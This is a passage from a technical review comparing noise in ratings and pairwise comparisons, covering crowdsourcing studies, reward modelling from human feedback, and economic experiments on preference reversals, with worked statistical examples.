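Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues estimated the noise factor c for seven datasets. If c is read as the ratio of rating noise to comparison noise, a value above 1 means that ratings are noisier than comparisons.

The estimate was 1.5 for 60 compressed videos with high dynamic range (HDR), meaning a wide range of brightness. The data come from *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, by Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues, where MOS is the mean opinion score, or average rating. Fifteen people rated each video from 0 to 100 next to the undistorted original, and groups of 15 people compared pairs of videos. After ten seconds of viewing, people took an average of 6.1 seconds to decide on a rating and 1.2 seconds to choose between two videos. Zerman and colleagues found that the straight line relating ratings to comparison scores differed from scene to scene.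 Fitting one line to all the scenes counts any remaining difference between them as rating noise.

The estimates for the two sets of still images fell on opposite sides of 1. The estimate was 1.24 for TID2013, based on 21 people who rated 175 of its images, and 0.8 for LIVE. The task was much the same in both, so the difference might come from how each laboratory trained and selected its raters.

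Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues caution, in discussing other data, that c reflects the number of measurements as well as the variability of observers. If the model were exactly right, more answers would make the estimate of c more precise but would not systematically raise or lower it, apart from the small-sample bias described above. Real models never fit exactly, however. When one mode has far more answers, it largely determines the rewards, and the misfit shows up as noise in the other mode. TID2013 has over 500,000 comparisons and fewer than 4,000 ratings, so some of its rating noise could come from this misfit.

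### Tasks with known answers

A high c shows that ratings scatter more, but not that they are further from the truth. For that, researchers need questions with known answers. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 participants, whom the researchers randomly assigned to give numbers or to compare pairs. Five tasks had correct answers:

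- the share of a box that a circle fills
- people's ages in photographs
- distances between American cities
- the number of misspelled words in a paragraph
- the frequency of a piano tone

The other two asked for opinions, about advertising taglines and about the relevance of image search results.

Ratings can be less informative than comparisons, even though two ratings are enough to put two items in order. The argument that ratings must be at least as informative fails because it assumes that people compare two items by scoring each one in their heads and subtracting. To test the argument, Shah and colleagues turned each participant's ratings into orderings of consecutive items, counting a tie as half an error. An expanded version of their paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), reports that these orderings were wrong more often than direct comparisons in all five tasks with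 correct answers. The gap was widest for circles, at 17% against 6%. For the opinion tasks, the researchers measured how often participants disagreed with each other. Ratings did worse on search results (35% against 31%) but slightly better on taglines (42% against 44%).

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later fitted their pooled model to four of the tasks. The table shows their results beside the raw errors. The estimation error is the typical distance between estimated and true values after scaling.

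| Task | Wrong order: ratings | Wrong order: comparisons | c | Estimation error: ratings | Estimation error: comparisons | Estimation error: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano tones | 29% | 20% | 1.74 | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 |
| City distances | 20% | 17% | 0.91 | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Spelling mistakes | 42% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 |
| Ages | 17% | 13% | 0.76 | 0.442 | none | 0.388 |

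The unconnected comparisons of ages gave no estimate on their own.

In three of the four tasks (distances, spelling and ages), comparisons put fewer pairs in the wrong order than ratings did, but the fitted value of c implies that the ratings were less noisy. Either of two effects could explain this. If a participant guesses that two people are both 30, the raw figures count half an error, even though both guesses may be close. Inattentive participants who get obvious pairs wrong also raise the model's estimate of comparison noise disproportionately. Neither paper tests for these effects.

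Pooling worked well for distances. If the two modes make independent errors, the best weighted average of two estimates with errors of 0.258 and 0.304 should have an error of about 0.20, and the pooled model's error was 0.189. The same calculation gives 0.28 for piano tones and 0.61 for spelling, but the pooled errors were 0.334 and 0.892, both worse than the better mode alone. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues observe that pooling suffers when one mode is much less accurate than the other. Shared mistakes are another likely reason, especially for spelling. If most people overlook the same misspelled words, both modes will be wrong about the same paragraphs. Neither noise parameter captures these mistakes, because they don't make the answers more scattered. The spelling figures are also less certain because the task had only eight paragraphs.

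One result in favour of comparisons deserves little weight. Shah and colleagues estimated distances from the answers of five randomly chosen participants in each mode and repeated this 100 times. The average rank correlation with the true distances (Kendall's tau) was 0.547 for comparisons and 0.085 for ratings. The 2014 paper also reported that ratings put 46% of distances in the wrong order, but the expanded version changes this to 20% and leaves the correlations the same. A correlation near zero is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 20%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues analysed the distance ratings and found a rank correlation (Spearman's) of 0.982 with the true distances.

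### How long each answer takes

Participants finished the comparison version sooner in all seven of Shah and colleagues' tasks. The median time was 31 seconds rather than 70 for ages, and 316 rather than 525 for spelling. These times cover a whole task, and the comparison version presented the questions in pairs, so it may have required fewer answers. For spelling, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues list a longer total time for comparisons (17,505 seconds) than for ratings (9,706 seconds).

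Ratings were faster than comparisons in a study of short videos. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 20 people to train simulated robots by judging clips one or two seconds long. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing the better of two, in random order. They made 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons a minute. A comparison involves watching two clips. For one robot, a running cheetah, comparisons took more than twice as long as ratings because many of the pairs looked very similar.

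White and colleagues rescale the reward of each clip to run from 0 to 1 and include a noise parameter k. With two categories and a boundary at b, their formula reduces to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·[r − b]))

so k is a rationality coefficient for ratings. They set its value in advance and do not estimate it, and they train a separate reward model for each mode, so the study does not measure relative noise directly. The robots learned about as well or better from ratings. But participants gave about 60% more ratings than comparisons in the same time, which could make up for noisier answers. The averages are also fragile. Of the seven people who trained the cheetah with ratings, one ended with a score below −10, while the others' final scores were all positive and mostly above 20.

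In another test, one of the researchers rated clips of the cheetah using between two and eight categories. The robot learned better with three to seven categories than with two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that with too many categories, it is hard to give each one a clear meaning and use it consistently. If so, the noise in ratings depends partly on the rating scale.

### Whether either mode is noisier

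High agreement in one mode is not enough to estimate its noise parameter. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants judged which of two captions fitted an image better, and any two participants agreed 95% of the time on average. If every comparison were equally hard, each participant would choose the better caption about 97% of the time, so β times the reward difference would be about 3.6. β would then be 1.2 if the captions were three rating points apart and 3.6 if they were one point apart. The paper attributes some of the agreement to large differences in quality between the captions, so the 95% reflects easy comparisons as well as reliable participants.

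Across the seven datasets that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues analysed, the fitted ratio ranges from 0.76 to 1.74, with four values below 1, so neither choices nor ratings are noisier in general. The results may depend on whether people already know how to use the scale. Most people have practice guessing ages in years, but few can name the frequency of a piano tone, although many can hear which of two tones is higher. Counting misspelled words already produces a number, and a comparison requires two counts. These explanations fit the results, but the tasks were not designed to test them.

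The choice of mode also depends on how much information each answer gives. Shah and colleagues proved that, when answers are spread evenly over the items, the lowest achievable worst-case error depends in the same way on the number of items and answers in both modes, so which mode is better depends only on the noise levels and the range of rewards. At best, their bounds guarantee that comparisons are better if a rating is at least about nine times as noisy as a comparison, and that ratings are better if a rating has at most about a seventieth of a comparison's noise. All the fitted ratios lie far from both thresholds, in the range where the bounds don't determine which mode is better.

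For a large set of closely matched items in Thurstone's model, one rating and one comparison provide equal Fisher information when rating noise is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times comparison noise. The ratio for TID2013 is almost exactly this, at 1.24. But people made about 2.3 comparisons of those images in the time it took to make one rating, which lowers the break-even ratio to 0.83. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend estimating the ratio, c, in a pilot study, then collecting ratings if it is below 1 and comparisons if it is above. At these speeds, that rule favours ratings too much for close items, and it can favour them too little for items that are far apart, because comparisons of such items carry little information.

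Shah and colleagues suggest estimating the noise in each mode from a few questions with known answers. Questions about a person's taste in films have no known correct answers, so a pilot study can measure only how much the answers vary, unless researchers assign the rewards themselves. To separate inconsistency from disagreement between people, participants would each need to rate and compare the same items more than once.

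## What a noise parameter can and cannot represent

A pilot study can measure how much a person's answers vary, and a pooled model will convert that variation into values of β and σ. What those values mean depends on three premises that such models usually share:

- One reward lies behind both feedback modes.
- In each mode, the expected answer rises with reward. The item with the higher reward wins more than half of its comparisons and gets the higher expected rating.
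- Noise changes only how widely the answers scatter.

Together they imply that if A's reward is higher than B's, A wins most comparisons for any positive β and has the higher expected rating for any σ. With enough answers, the majority of choices and the average ratings must therefore put A and B in the same order. The noise parameters affect only how many answers it takes for that order to become clear.

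### Reversals that noise explains

Individual choices and ratings can still conflict often, and mostly in one direction. Suppose A is better, and people choose it 90% of the time but rate it higher only 60% of the time. A pooled model produces these figures with a reward difference of 1, a β of about 2.2 and a σ of about 2.8. If errors in the two modes are independent, 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of people choose A but rate B higher, while 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% choose B but rate A higher. The first conflict is six times as common as the second, even though choices and ratings depend on the same rewards, because ratings are wrong more often than choices.

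The same arithmetic undermines a common measure of preference reversal. Researchers often compare the share of safe-bet choosers who put a higher price on the long shot with the share of long-shot choosers who put a higher price on the safe bet. According to Braga's *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, the first share is usually between 50% and 80% and the second below 20%. But suppose people choose the long shot 60% of the time and price it higher 80% of the time, independently. Then 80% of those who chose the safe bet will reverse, but only 20% of those who chose the long shot, even though both choices and prices favour the long shot. In this simple model the two shares must add up to 100%, whereas in most experiments they add up to between 70% and 90%. This shortfall is not decisive, because the sum also falls below 100% when people differ in which bet they prefer.

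Choices alone can show a similar imbalance. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2015) describes hypothetical people who choose equally often between a safe bet and a long shot, and who value both at the same sure sum of money. When offered a somewhat larger sum, they choose the long shot over the money 27% of the time but the safe bet over the money only 7% of the time, because their choices about the long shot are noisier. About 12.6% of them will pick the long shot over the money, the money over the safe bet, and the safe bet over the long shot. Only 2.6% will make the opposite three choices. In a sample of 100, this difference would probably count as systematic under a standard significance test. Blavatskyy's *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice* bases a full model of reversals on noisy choice.

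In the example with 36% and 6%, most choices and most ratings favour A. So the three premises are compatible with one direction of reversal being much more common than the other, but not with most choices favouring one option while most ratings favour the other.

### Fitting two majorities that disagree

Suppose A wins 70 of 100 comparisons with B, but 100 ratings of each item average 5 for A and 6 for B, with a standard deviation of 2 for each item. Chance alone would rarely produce either result, since the majority for A is four standard errors from an even split and the gap in ratings is 3.5 standard errors from zero. A modeller fixes the slope of the rating link at 1 and fits the rewards along with β and σ.

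The comparisons fit perfectly whenever β·d = log(70/30), or about 0.85. The ratings fit best when d = −1. For any other d, the best σ² is 4 + (1 + d)²/4, and the log-likelihood of the ratings falls by

100 × log[1 + (1 + d)²/16]

For A to have the higher reward, d must be positive, and a smaller d then fits the ratings better. At d = 0.1, fitting the comparisons requires a β of 8.5, and the loss is 7.3. At d = 0.01, it requires a β of 85, and the loss is 6.2. As d approaches zero and β grows to infinity, the loss approaches 6.1.

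If B has the higher reward, every positive β predicts that most choices favour B, but most favour A. The best available β is therefore 0, which treats choices as coin flips. The ratings then fit perfectly at d = −1, and the comparisons contribute a loss of 8.2. The loss is only 6.1 when A's reward is slightly higher than B's, so the optimiser settles on that solution.

The fitted parameters don't describe a real person, because they imply that A and B have almost exactly the same reward and that this person detects tiny differences in reward with extreme precision. The conflict between choices and ratings barely changes the rating noise, which rises from 2 to 2.06. Giving choices and ratings separate rewards would make the data about 430 times as probable, but the modeller can find this out only by fitting that second model.

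Adding enough ratings with the same averages and spread reverses the ranking. Each additional rating per item adds about 0.06 to the loss for putting A first, while the loss for putting B first depends only on the comparisons. From 136 ratings per item, B comes first, β drops from near infinity to 0, and the model treats the choices as random, even though the person's behaviour is the same. The ranking depends on the ratio of ratings to comparisons, and B comes first when there are more than about 1.36 ratings per item for every comparison. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would leave the ranking unchanged and make the fit look far more certain about it.

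If the modeller fixes the noise parameters in advance, their values determine the order, as with the thriller and the comedy. With σ at 2 and 100 ratings per item, A comes first if β is above 0.625 and B comes first if it is below.

Something close to the coin-flip solution occurs in real data. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed, and rejected, a model in which everyone has a true preference between the two bets, and choices and prices have separate error rates. Braga fitted it to the answers of their 173 students. In the best fit, 12% of preferences are for the safe bet, the prices never put the bets in the wrong order, and the choices are wrong 46% of the time. A statistical test still rejected the model.

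### When other items share the noise parameters

Most datasets contain many items, and one β and one σ apply to all of them, which rules out the extreme solutions. Suppose hundreds of other pairs show no conflict and imply a β of 1 and a σ of 2. In these pairs, an item rated one point above another wins 73% of their comparisons. If β were 85, the higher-rated item would never lose, and if β were 0, it would win half the time, so these pairs exclude both values.

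With β = 1 and σ = 2, the best fit for the conflicting pair puts A ahead by 0.2. The model then predicts that A wins 55% of comparisons and has an average rating 0.2 points above B's, but A actually wins 70% and its average is one point below B's. The loss is 13.7, more than twice what it was when β and σ were fitted to this pair alone. Sharing the parameters therefore makes the conflict easier to detect if someone checks the predictions for each pair and mode separately, but the estimated reward is still a compromise that neither mode supports.

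Conflicts in many pairs are harder to notice because fitting adjusts the shared parameters to them. Suppose a large set of comparisons has settled the rewards, and ratings carry a mode effect that varies across items with a standard deviation of one point. If the true rating noise is 2, the fitted σ will be about √5, or 2.24, which looks like a slightly less careful rater. Under the fitted model, the average of 100 ratings of one item should be accurate to within about 0.22 points, but the mode effect makes the typical error about one point.

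### Ratings near the end of the scale

Opposed majorities mean that at least one premise is false, but not necessarily the premise that there is a single reward, because noise can also shift an average.

MovieLens members cannot give more than five stars. A member who would give a film six stars on a good day has to give it five, but can still give it three on a bad day. Noise therefore lowers the average rating of films near the top of the scale and raises it for films near the bottom. If all films are equally noisy, this only moves the averages closer together, and a film with a higher reward still has a higher expected rating.

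When two films differ in noise, choices can favor one while average ratings favor the other, and collecting more data won't remove the difference. Suppose one film has a reward of 4.5 stars, and impressions of it vary with a standard deviation of 2, while another has a reward of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If impressions beyond the ends of the rating scale are recorded as the nearest end, the first film averages about 3.9 stars and the second about 4.2. But in a choice based on the same impressions, the first film wins 56% of the time.

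Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018), demonstrate such inversions for ratings in ordered categories and show that averaging several ratings does not remove them. They also surveyed three psychology journals for articles that mentioned such rating scales, and every article that analysed the ratings treated them as plain numbers, as a straight-line link does. Liddell and Kruschke instead recommend models with category cutoffs, which can represent a separate spread for each item.

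With cutoffs, ratings may not even determine which of two items has the higher average impression. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) studied surveys in which people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. It found that standard models cannot determine which of two groups is happier on average unless the groups' variances are exactly equal, because the categories have an order but no fixed distances between them. For example, one item's impressions might be normally distributed with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 2. Replacing every impression x and every cutoff by eˣ leaves all the ratings the same, because each impression stays between the same two cutoffs. But each item's mean becomes e^(mean + variance/2), which is e^4.6 for the first item and e^6.2 for the second,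 so the second item now has the higher average.

This stretching does not affect comparisons, because the larger of two impressions stays larger. But comparisons show which item makes the better impression more often, and when the spreads of the impressions differ, that item may not have the higher average.

### Noise in a person's tastes

The β in a pooled model describes errors made after a person has worked out what each option is worth. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, call this response noise and distinguish it from preference noise, which is variation in the tastes that determine those values. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022) raises the possibility that the features of the options are distorted before a person computes any values, which would make even perfectly sensible choices look random.

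Preference noise can shift the majority choice because the values of options often depend nonlinearly on a person's tastes. Bhatia and Loomes consider a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble with a 50% chance of $10 and otherwise nothing. A person's utility for x dollars is x^α, where α measures her taste for risk. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 10^α and the certain $5 is worth 5^α, so she prefers the certain $5 when α is below 1 and the gamble when α is above 1. Suppose α varies over time, uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4. Its mean is 0.9, and 60% of the time she prefers the certain $5.

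If she made no errors, she would take the gamble 40% of the time. If α stayed at 0.9 and there were only response noise, at the level the researchers assume, she would take it 43% of the time. With both kinds of noise, she takes it 53% of the time. When she is cautious, the sure sum is better by at most about 0.65 units of utility, so she often picks the gamble by mistake. When she is bold, the gamble can be better by as much as 3 units, so she hardly ever picks the sure sum by mistake. Each kind of noise is symmetric around zero, but together they make her choose the gamble more than half the time, even though she usually prefers the sure sum.

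A model that contains only response noise misestimates such a person's tastes. Bhatia and Loomes simulated choices with both kinds of noise, then fitted α with a model that left out preference noise. Simulated people who were neutral about risk appeared to dislike it, and those who strongly disliked risk appeared to dislike it less than they did. Leaving out preference noise also distorted the noise parameter. The estimates were accurate when the fitted model included both kinds of noise.

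An example in *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows how this could make choices and ratings disagree. It uses the same range of tastes, 0.4 to 1.4, with no response noise. A person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a 5% chance of 20 units, and takes the sure option 60% of the time. But her utility for the gamble, averaged over her moods, is about 1.05, while her utility for the sure option is always 1. If she rated both options at random moments, and her ratings were a linear function of her utility at the time, the gamble would have the higher average rating. Her choices and ratings would then favour different options even with no mode effect. The difference is small, though. Her utility for the gamble has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so it would take roughly a thousand ratings to establish that its average is above 1.

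The two examples also define what the person "really" prefers differently. Bhatia and Loomes use her central taste, α = 0.9, which makes the majority for the gamble misleading. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use average utility, which would make the majority in Bhatia and Loomes's example correct, because the gamble has the higher average utility there too. When tastes vary, "the reward" could mean either utility at the central taste or average utility, and a modeller has to decide which one the pooled model should estimate.

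Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also state more generally that if the noise can have any distribution with a mean of zero, choice frequencies cannot reveal which of two options has the higher average utility. People may choose A 70% of the time even though B has the higher average utility, if they prefer B strongly enough the other 30% of the time. If the noise is symmetric, the option chosen more often is the one with the higher average utility. Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models assume this symmetry, which cannot be tested with choices alone. Data on how long people take to choose sometimes provide the missing evidence.

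### Items that are harder to judge

Pooled models usually give all ratings the same σ, but some items are much harder to evaluate than others. Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to state the value of the same bets four times. For a bet with an 80% chance of £12, the standard deviation of a person's four values averaged £0.88. For a bet with a 25% chance of £50, it averaged £4.32.

Unequal noise cannot reverse the order of items by itself. If errors average zero, each item's expected rating stays the same, and if they are also symmetric, the better item still wins most comparisons. However, using a single σ would give some ratings too much weight and others too little, and the order can change if the errors on some items are biased upward or downward.

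Random pricing favours bets with larger top prizes, because a sensible price lies between nothing and the most that the bet can pay. Braga works out what happens if people sometimes price at random within that range. If a safe bet offers a 97% chance of £8 and a long shot offers a 31% chance of £32, their random prices average £4 and £16. Someone who prefers the safe bet but prices both bets at random would price the long shot higher 87.5% of the time.

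Even with half as much carelessness, most choices can favor one bet while most prices favor the other. Suppose a person values the safe bet at £7 and the long shot at £6, and half of her answers in each mode are random. She picks the safe bet in 75% of choices, because a random choice is still right half the time. By Braga's formula, she prices the long shot higher about 60% of the time. Her average prices are £5.50 for the safe bet and £11 for the long shot. These figures come from an extreme case, since Braga regards completely random prices as unrealistic and expects most errors to be smaller and more symmetric.

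Her median prices are still £7 and £6, in the correct order, because the median does not depend on how far the random answers stray. Medians also protect against preference noise. If a single taste such as α varies, and the price of each bet rises with it, the median price of each bet is the price she would name at her median taste. Without response noise, most of her choices also follow that median taste, so the two modes must agree.

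### Opposed majorities in repeated answers

Loomes and Pogrebna ran a test of this kind with 184 participants, using the £12 and £50 bets. Each participant chose between the bets eight times and valued each bet four times, with many other questions in between. The researchers tried to make the two tasks as alike as possible. The valuation task did not mention buying or selling, and participants answered by moving a slider that always started at zero.

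117 participants chose the safe bet most of the time but gave the long shot a higher median value. Only one participant showed the opposite pattern. Of the 127 people who chose the safe bet all eight times, 102 gave the long shot the higher median value. If the safe bet had the higher reward for these people, and valuation errors were symmetric, fewer than half of them should have done so. The conflicts were not marginal, since 85 of them put the long shot's median value above £12, the most that the safe bet could pay.

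The researchers also inferred values from choices alone, by offering each bet against a series of sure sums. By that measure, only 13 participants showed a conflict, 12 of them in the usual direction. The average value of the long shot was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 when participants stated it. For the safe bet, the averages were £8.18 and £8.87. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either set of values the true one.

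Participants were consistent within each mode. People who stated high values for the £50 bet also stated high values for a similar long shot, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the values they stated for the £50 bet had a correlation of only 0.17 with the values their choices implied. A pooled model would have to treat that mismatch as noise.

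## Economists' noise models of preference reversals

Most economic theories assume that a person who prefers one bet to another will choose it and also put a higher price on it. Preference reversals contradict this, so economists had reason to hope that the reversals were only mistakes. Loomes and Pogrebna recount that Grether and Plott brought the effect to other economists' attention in 1979. Grether and Plott had expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to eliminate the effect, or at least greatly reduce it. It persisted, and many later experiments have found it too.

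In a standard reversal, a person chooses the safe bet but values the long shot more highly. In a nonstandard reversal, she chooses the long shot but values the safe bet more highly. Three experiments measured both kinds of reversal with the same two bets, a 70% chance of a modest prize and a 25% chance of a prize just over three times as large. Butler and Loomes (2007) used Australian dollars, *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) used US dollars, and *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used Chinese yuan. Participants valued each bet twice, first by naming a sum of money that would be equally good, and also by naming a chance of some larger prize that would be equally good.

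| Experiment | Form of valuation | Standard reversals | Nonstandard reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Loomes | money | 57% | 1% |
| Butler and Loomes | probability | 4% | 20% |
| Collins and James | money | 48% | 7% |
| Collins and James | probability | 22% | 15% |
| Shi and colleagues | money | 43% | 5% |
| Shi and colleagues | probability | 9% | 20% |

When people answer in money, most reversals are standard. When they answer in probabilities, nonstandard reversals are more common than standard ones in two of the experiments and nearly as common in the third. A mode effect could explain this if people give extra weight to whichever part of a bet has the same units as the answer, which psychologists call scale compatibility. Noise could also explain it if the errors have the right distribution.

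### Errors that change with the decision

Braga fitted an error model to Lichtenstein and Slovic's data and rejected it. The model used the same two error rates regardless of the bets. It also failed on Lichtenstein and Slovic's two other experiments.

In later models, the chance of an error depends on the decision. Hey and Orme (1994) add normally distributed noise to the difference in utility between two bets, much as Thurstone did, so people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Their model covers choices between two options and doesn't obviously extend to prices. Loomes and Sugden (1995) let tastes vary instead. For each decision, a person draws a complete ranking of the options at random from a personal collection and follows it. This model also covers prices, because naming a price amounts to picking one option from a long list.

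Braga worked out how far choices and prices can diverge in such a model. A person who chooses the safe bet half the time could price it higher anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5% of the time, but the extremes require very unusual mixes of tastes. When tastes varied only in risk attitude, with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the frequencies of choosing the safe bet and pricing it higher differed by less than 20 percentage points for the bets in the best-known experiments, and by less than 10 points unless the person chose the safe bet at least 75% of the time.

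Braga also analysed an experiment in which people sold bets at auction under one of two rules. In theory, both rules make it best to ask for what a bet is worth. After five rounds, the rule that set the price at the second-lowest bid produced 16 standard and 15 nonstandard reversals among 87 sets of answers. The rule that set it at the second-highest bid produced 30 standard and 7 nonstandard reversals among 86. A model in which the auction rule has no effect cannot fit both results with the same parameters. Noise alone seems enough to explain the nearly even split under the first rule, but the uneven split under the second needs a further cause.

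### Blavatskyy's model

Blavatskyy proposed a model in 2009 in which the noise depends on what two bets have in common. For bets A and B, let A∧B be the best bet that is no better than either of them at any prize level. Let a be the amount by which A's expected utility exceeds that of A∧B, and let b be the same amount for B. The probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = φ(a) / [φ(a) + φ(b)]

where φ is a function that starts at zero and never decreases. Collins and James use φ(x) = x^α. The parameter α works like a rationality coefficient. If A is at least as good as B at every prize level, then A∧B is B itself, and the person always chooses A. A Bradley-Terry model would allow some mistakes even there.

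Suppose a person values bets at their average payout and has an α of 1. She chooses between a safe bet with a 70% chance of $15, worth $10.50, and a long shot with a 25% chance of $40, worth $10. The bets have in common a 25% chance of $15, worth $3.75. The safe bet is worth $6.75 more than that and the long shot $6.25 more, so she chooses the safe bet with probability 6.75/(6.75 + 6.25), or 52%.

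To price a bet, she behaves as if comparing it with every possible sum of money. The probability that she prefers the money rises from 0 when the sum is nothing to 1 when it equals the top prize. In Blavatskyy's model, this curve is the cumulative distribution of the prices she states. The median price is what the bet is worth to her, but the errors around it are lopsided because a price cannot go below zero or above the prize. Her prices for the safe bet have a mean of $9.57, and half fall between $6.56 and $13.13. Her prices for the long shot have a mean of $12.96, and half fall between $4 and $20. She prices the long shot higher 54% of the time, although she chooses the safe bet 52% of the time. Standard reversals then occur 28% of the time and nonstandard ones 22%.

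Now suppose she states what chance of winning $80 would be as good as each bet. Her answer can be as high as 70% for the safe bet but only 25% for the long shot, so any answer above 25% must be for the safe bet. She gives the safe bet the higher number 56% of the time, and the rates become 23% for standard reversals and 27% for nonstandard ones. One utility function and one noise parameter therefore reproduce the change of direction in the experiments, but the imbalance is much smaller than in the real data. The model still has to show that realistic parameters can make it large enough.

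### A grid of bets

Collins and James ran this test with 60 participants, who each made 90 decisions and were paid for one of them, picked at random. Their grid had nine pairs of bets, in two sets of five that shared one pair. In the first set, the prizes were $12 and $40, and the chances of winning fell in steps from 93% and 48% to 62% and 17%. In the second set, the chances were 70% and 25%, and the prizes rose from $2 and $30 to $42 and $70.

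In the pricing task, a participant owned a bet and named the lowest price at which she would sell it. A computer drew an offer at random. If the offer was above her price, she sold the bet for the amount of the offer. Otherwise, she played it. Stating her true value for the bet is the best strategy because her price determines only whether she sells, not how much she receives.

The probability task reversed the trade, so a participant started with a sum of money and named the lowest chance of winning $12 or $40 for which she would give it up. The computer then drew a chance at random, and if it was higher than hers, she exchanged the money for a bet with that chance. Two other tasks used the same procedure to exchange one bet for another, with $80 as the larger prize. Participants also chose between the paired bets, shown as pie charts. When a bet's chances came from a participant's own earlier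 answers, the researchers shifted them by one or two percentage points so that she would not be exactly indifferent.

Collins and James then estimated each person's α and attitude to risk from the prices, the probability answers about sums of money, and the choices. The table compares the reversals the fitted model predicts with those that occurred, each as a share of all pairs.

| What participants stated | Standard: observed | Standard: predicted | Nonstandard: observed | Nonstandard: predicted |
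|---|---|---|---|---|
| A price for a bet | 45.0% | 20.6% | 2.7% | 20.3% |
| A chance of $12 or $40 worth a given sum | 17.0% | 22.9% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| A chance of a smaller prize worth a given chance of $80 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 32.7% | 36.8% |
| A chance of $80 worth a given bet | 15.7% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 16.5% |

For prices, the model predicts a reversal rate of 41%, close to the observed 48%. But it predicts equal numbers in each direction, while almost all of the observed reversals were standard. Noise of this kind could therefore explain how often choices and prices conflict, but not the direction of the conflict.

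Participants made fewer reversals when they gave probability answers about sums of money. Of the 60 participants, 3 reversed in four or five of the five pairs, compared with 16 when they stated prices. These counts are not fully comparable, because the researchers had fixed the sums of money, so each pair could produce only one direction of reversal. Four pairs could produce only standard reversals and the fifth only nonstandard ones, which 52% of participants made. The pair in both parts of the grid gives a cleaner comparison, because participants valued the same two bets in money and as chances of $80. Going from money to chances, standard reversals fell from 48% to 22%, and nonstandard ones rose from 7% to 15%.

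Collins and James conclude that the form of the answer and random choice together explain reversals. Their evidence that random choice contributes is fairly good. They estimated the model without the two tasks involving $80, yet its predicted totals for those tasks were close to the observed ones. The predictions were less accurate for individual pairs. For the pair with the largest prizes, 35% of participants made a nonstandard reversal when stating a chance of $80, while the model predicted 15%. In that same task, a third of the answers were impossible under the model, because participants asked for a higher chance of $80 than the bet gave them of winning its smaller prize. Collins and James infer the role of the form of the answer from what the model fails to predict, since Blavatskyy's equations do not include it.

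Probability answers produced fewer reversals than prices, but they were not more accurate. When two bets had the same prize and different chances of winning, participants ranked them wrongly in 24% of comparisons between their probability answers and 18% of comparisons between their prices. Collins and James suggest that probability answers may produce fewer reversals only because they share more of their errors with choices between pie charts. If so, agreement between two feedback modes is weak evidence that either is accurate.

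Reversal rates also depend on which bets the experimenter picks. When people priced the bets, standard reversals rose from 32% for the pair with the highest chances of winning to 53% for the pair with the lowest. In the pair with the highest chances, the long shot paid $19.20 on average and the safe bet $11.16, so choosing the safe bet meant giving up about $8 on average. According to Shi and colleagues, *Stochastic choice and preference reversals* (Alós-Ferrer and co-authors, 2020) shows in theory and by experiment that reversals can come from attitudes to risk and the design of the bets, as well as from biases. A raw reversal rate therefore doesn't measure a mode effect.

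### Stable noise, unstable preferences

Collins and James also fitted the model separately to each person's prices, probability answers and choices, which tests the pooled model's assumption of a shared reward. Utility was x^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), where ρ is positive for people who dislike risk and negative for people who seek it. The table gives the rank correlations between people's estimates in different tasks.

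| Tasks compared | Risk parameter ρ | Noise parameter α |
|---|---|---|
| Prices and probability answers | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Prices and choices | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Probability answers and choices | −0.06 | 0.35 |

The correlations between tasks all differ reliably from zero for α, but none does for ρ. People who were erratic in one task tended to be erratic in the others, but their attitude to risk in one task did not help predict their attitude in another. A pooled model assumes nearly the opposite. Noise levels could still differ between modes, since the correlations show only that people rank in roughly the same order from least to most erratic, but the modes do not share the reward that the model assumes.

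*Supplement to “Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals”* (Collins and James, 2015) lists the estimates for every participant. Of the 57 people with a full set of estimates, 31 had prices that implied a taste for risk, and only 9 had choices that did. Participant 25 made a standard reversal in all five pairs. Her choices gave a ρ of 0.60, which makes a 70% chance of $12 worth $4.92 and a 25% chance of $40 worth $1.25. Her prices gave a ρ of −0.28, which makes the same bets worth $9.08 and $13.54.

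When the researchers fitted all her answers together, ρ was 0.34, a value that describes neither task. Her α was 4.05 for prices, 5.06 for probability answers and 7.17 for choices, but only 1.91 in the joint fit. She was fairly consistent within each task, and the differences between tasks showed up as extra noise in the joint fit. For 22 of the 57 people, the joint α was likewise lower than all three separate ones. Some of this drop would occur even if the tasks did not differ, because a model can fit a small set of answers more closely than a large one.

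ρ may be hard to estimate from a few dozen answers, and errors in the estimates could hide a real correlation that would support a single preference. With 57 people, a true correlation of 0.2 between prices and choices could easily go unnoticed. But α was estimated from the same answers, and its correlations were still detectable. Sampling error also does not explain why so many more people appeared fond of risk in their prices than in their choices.

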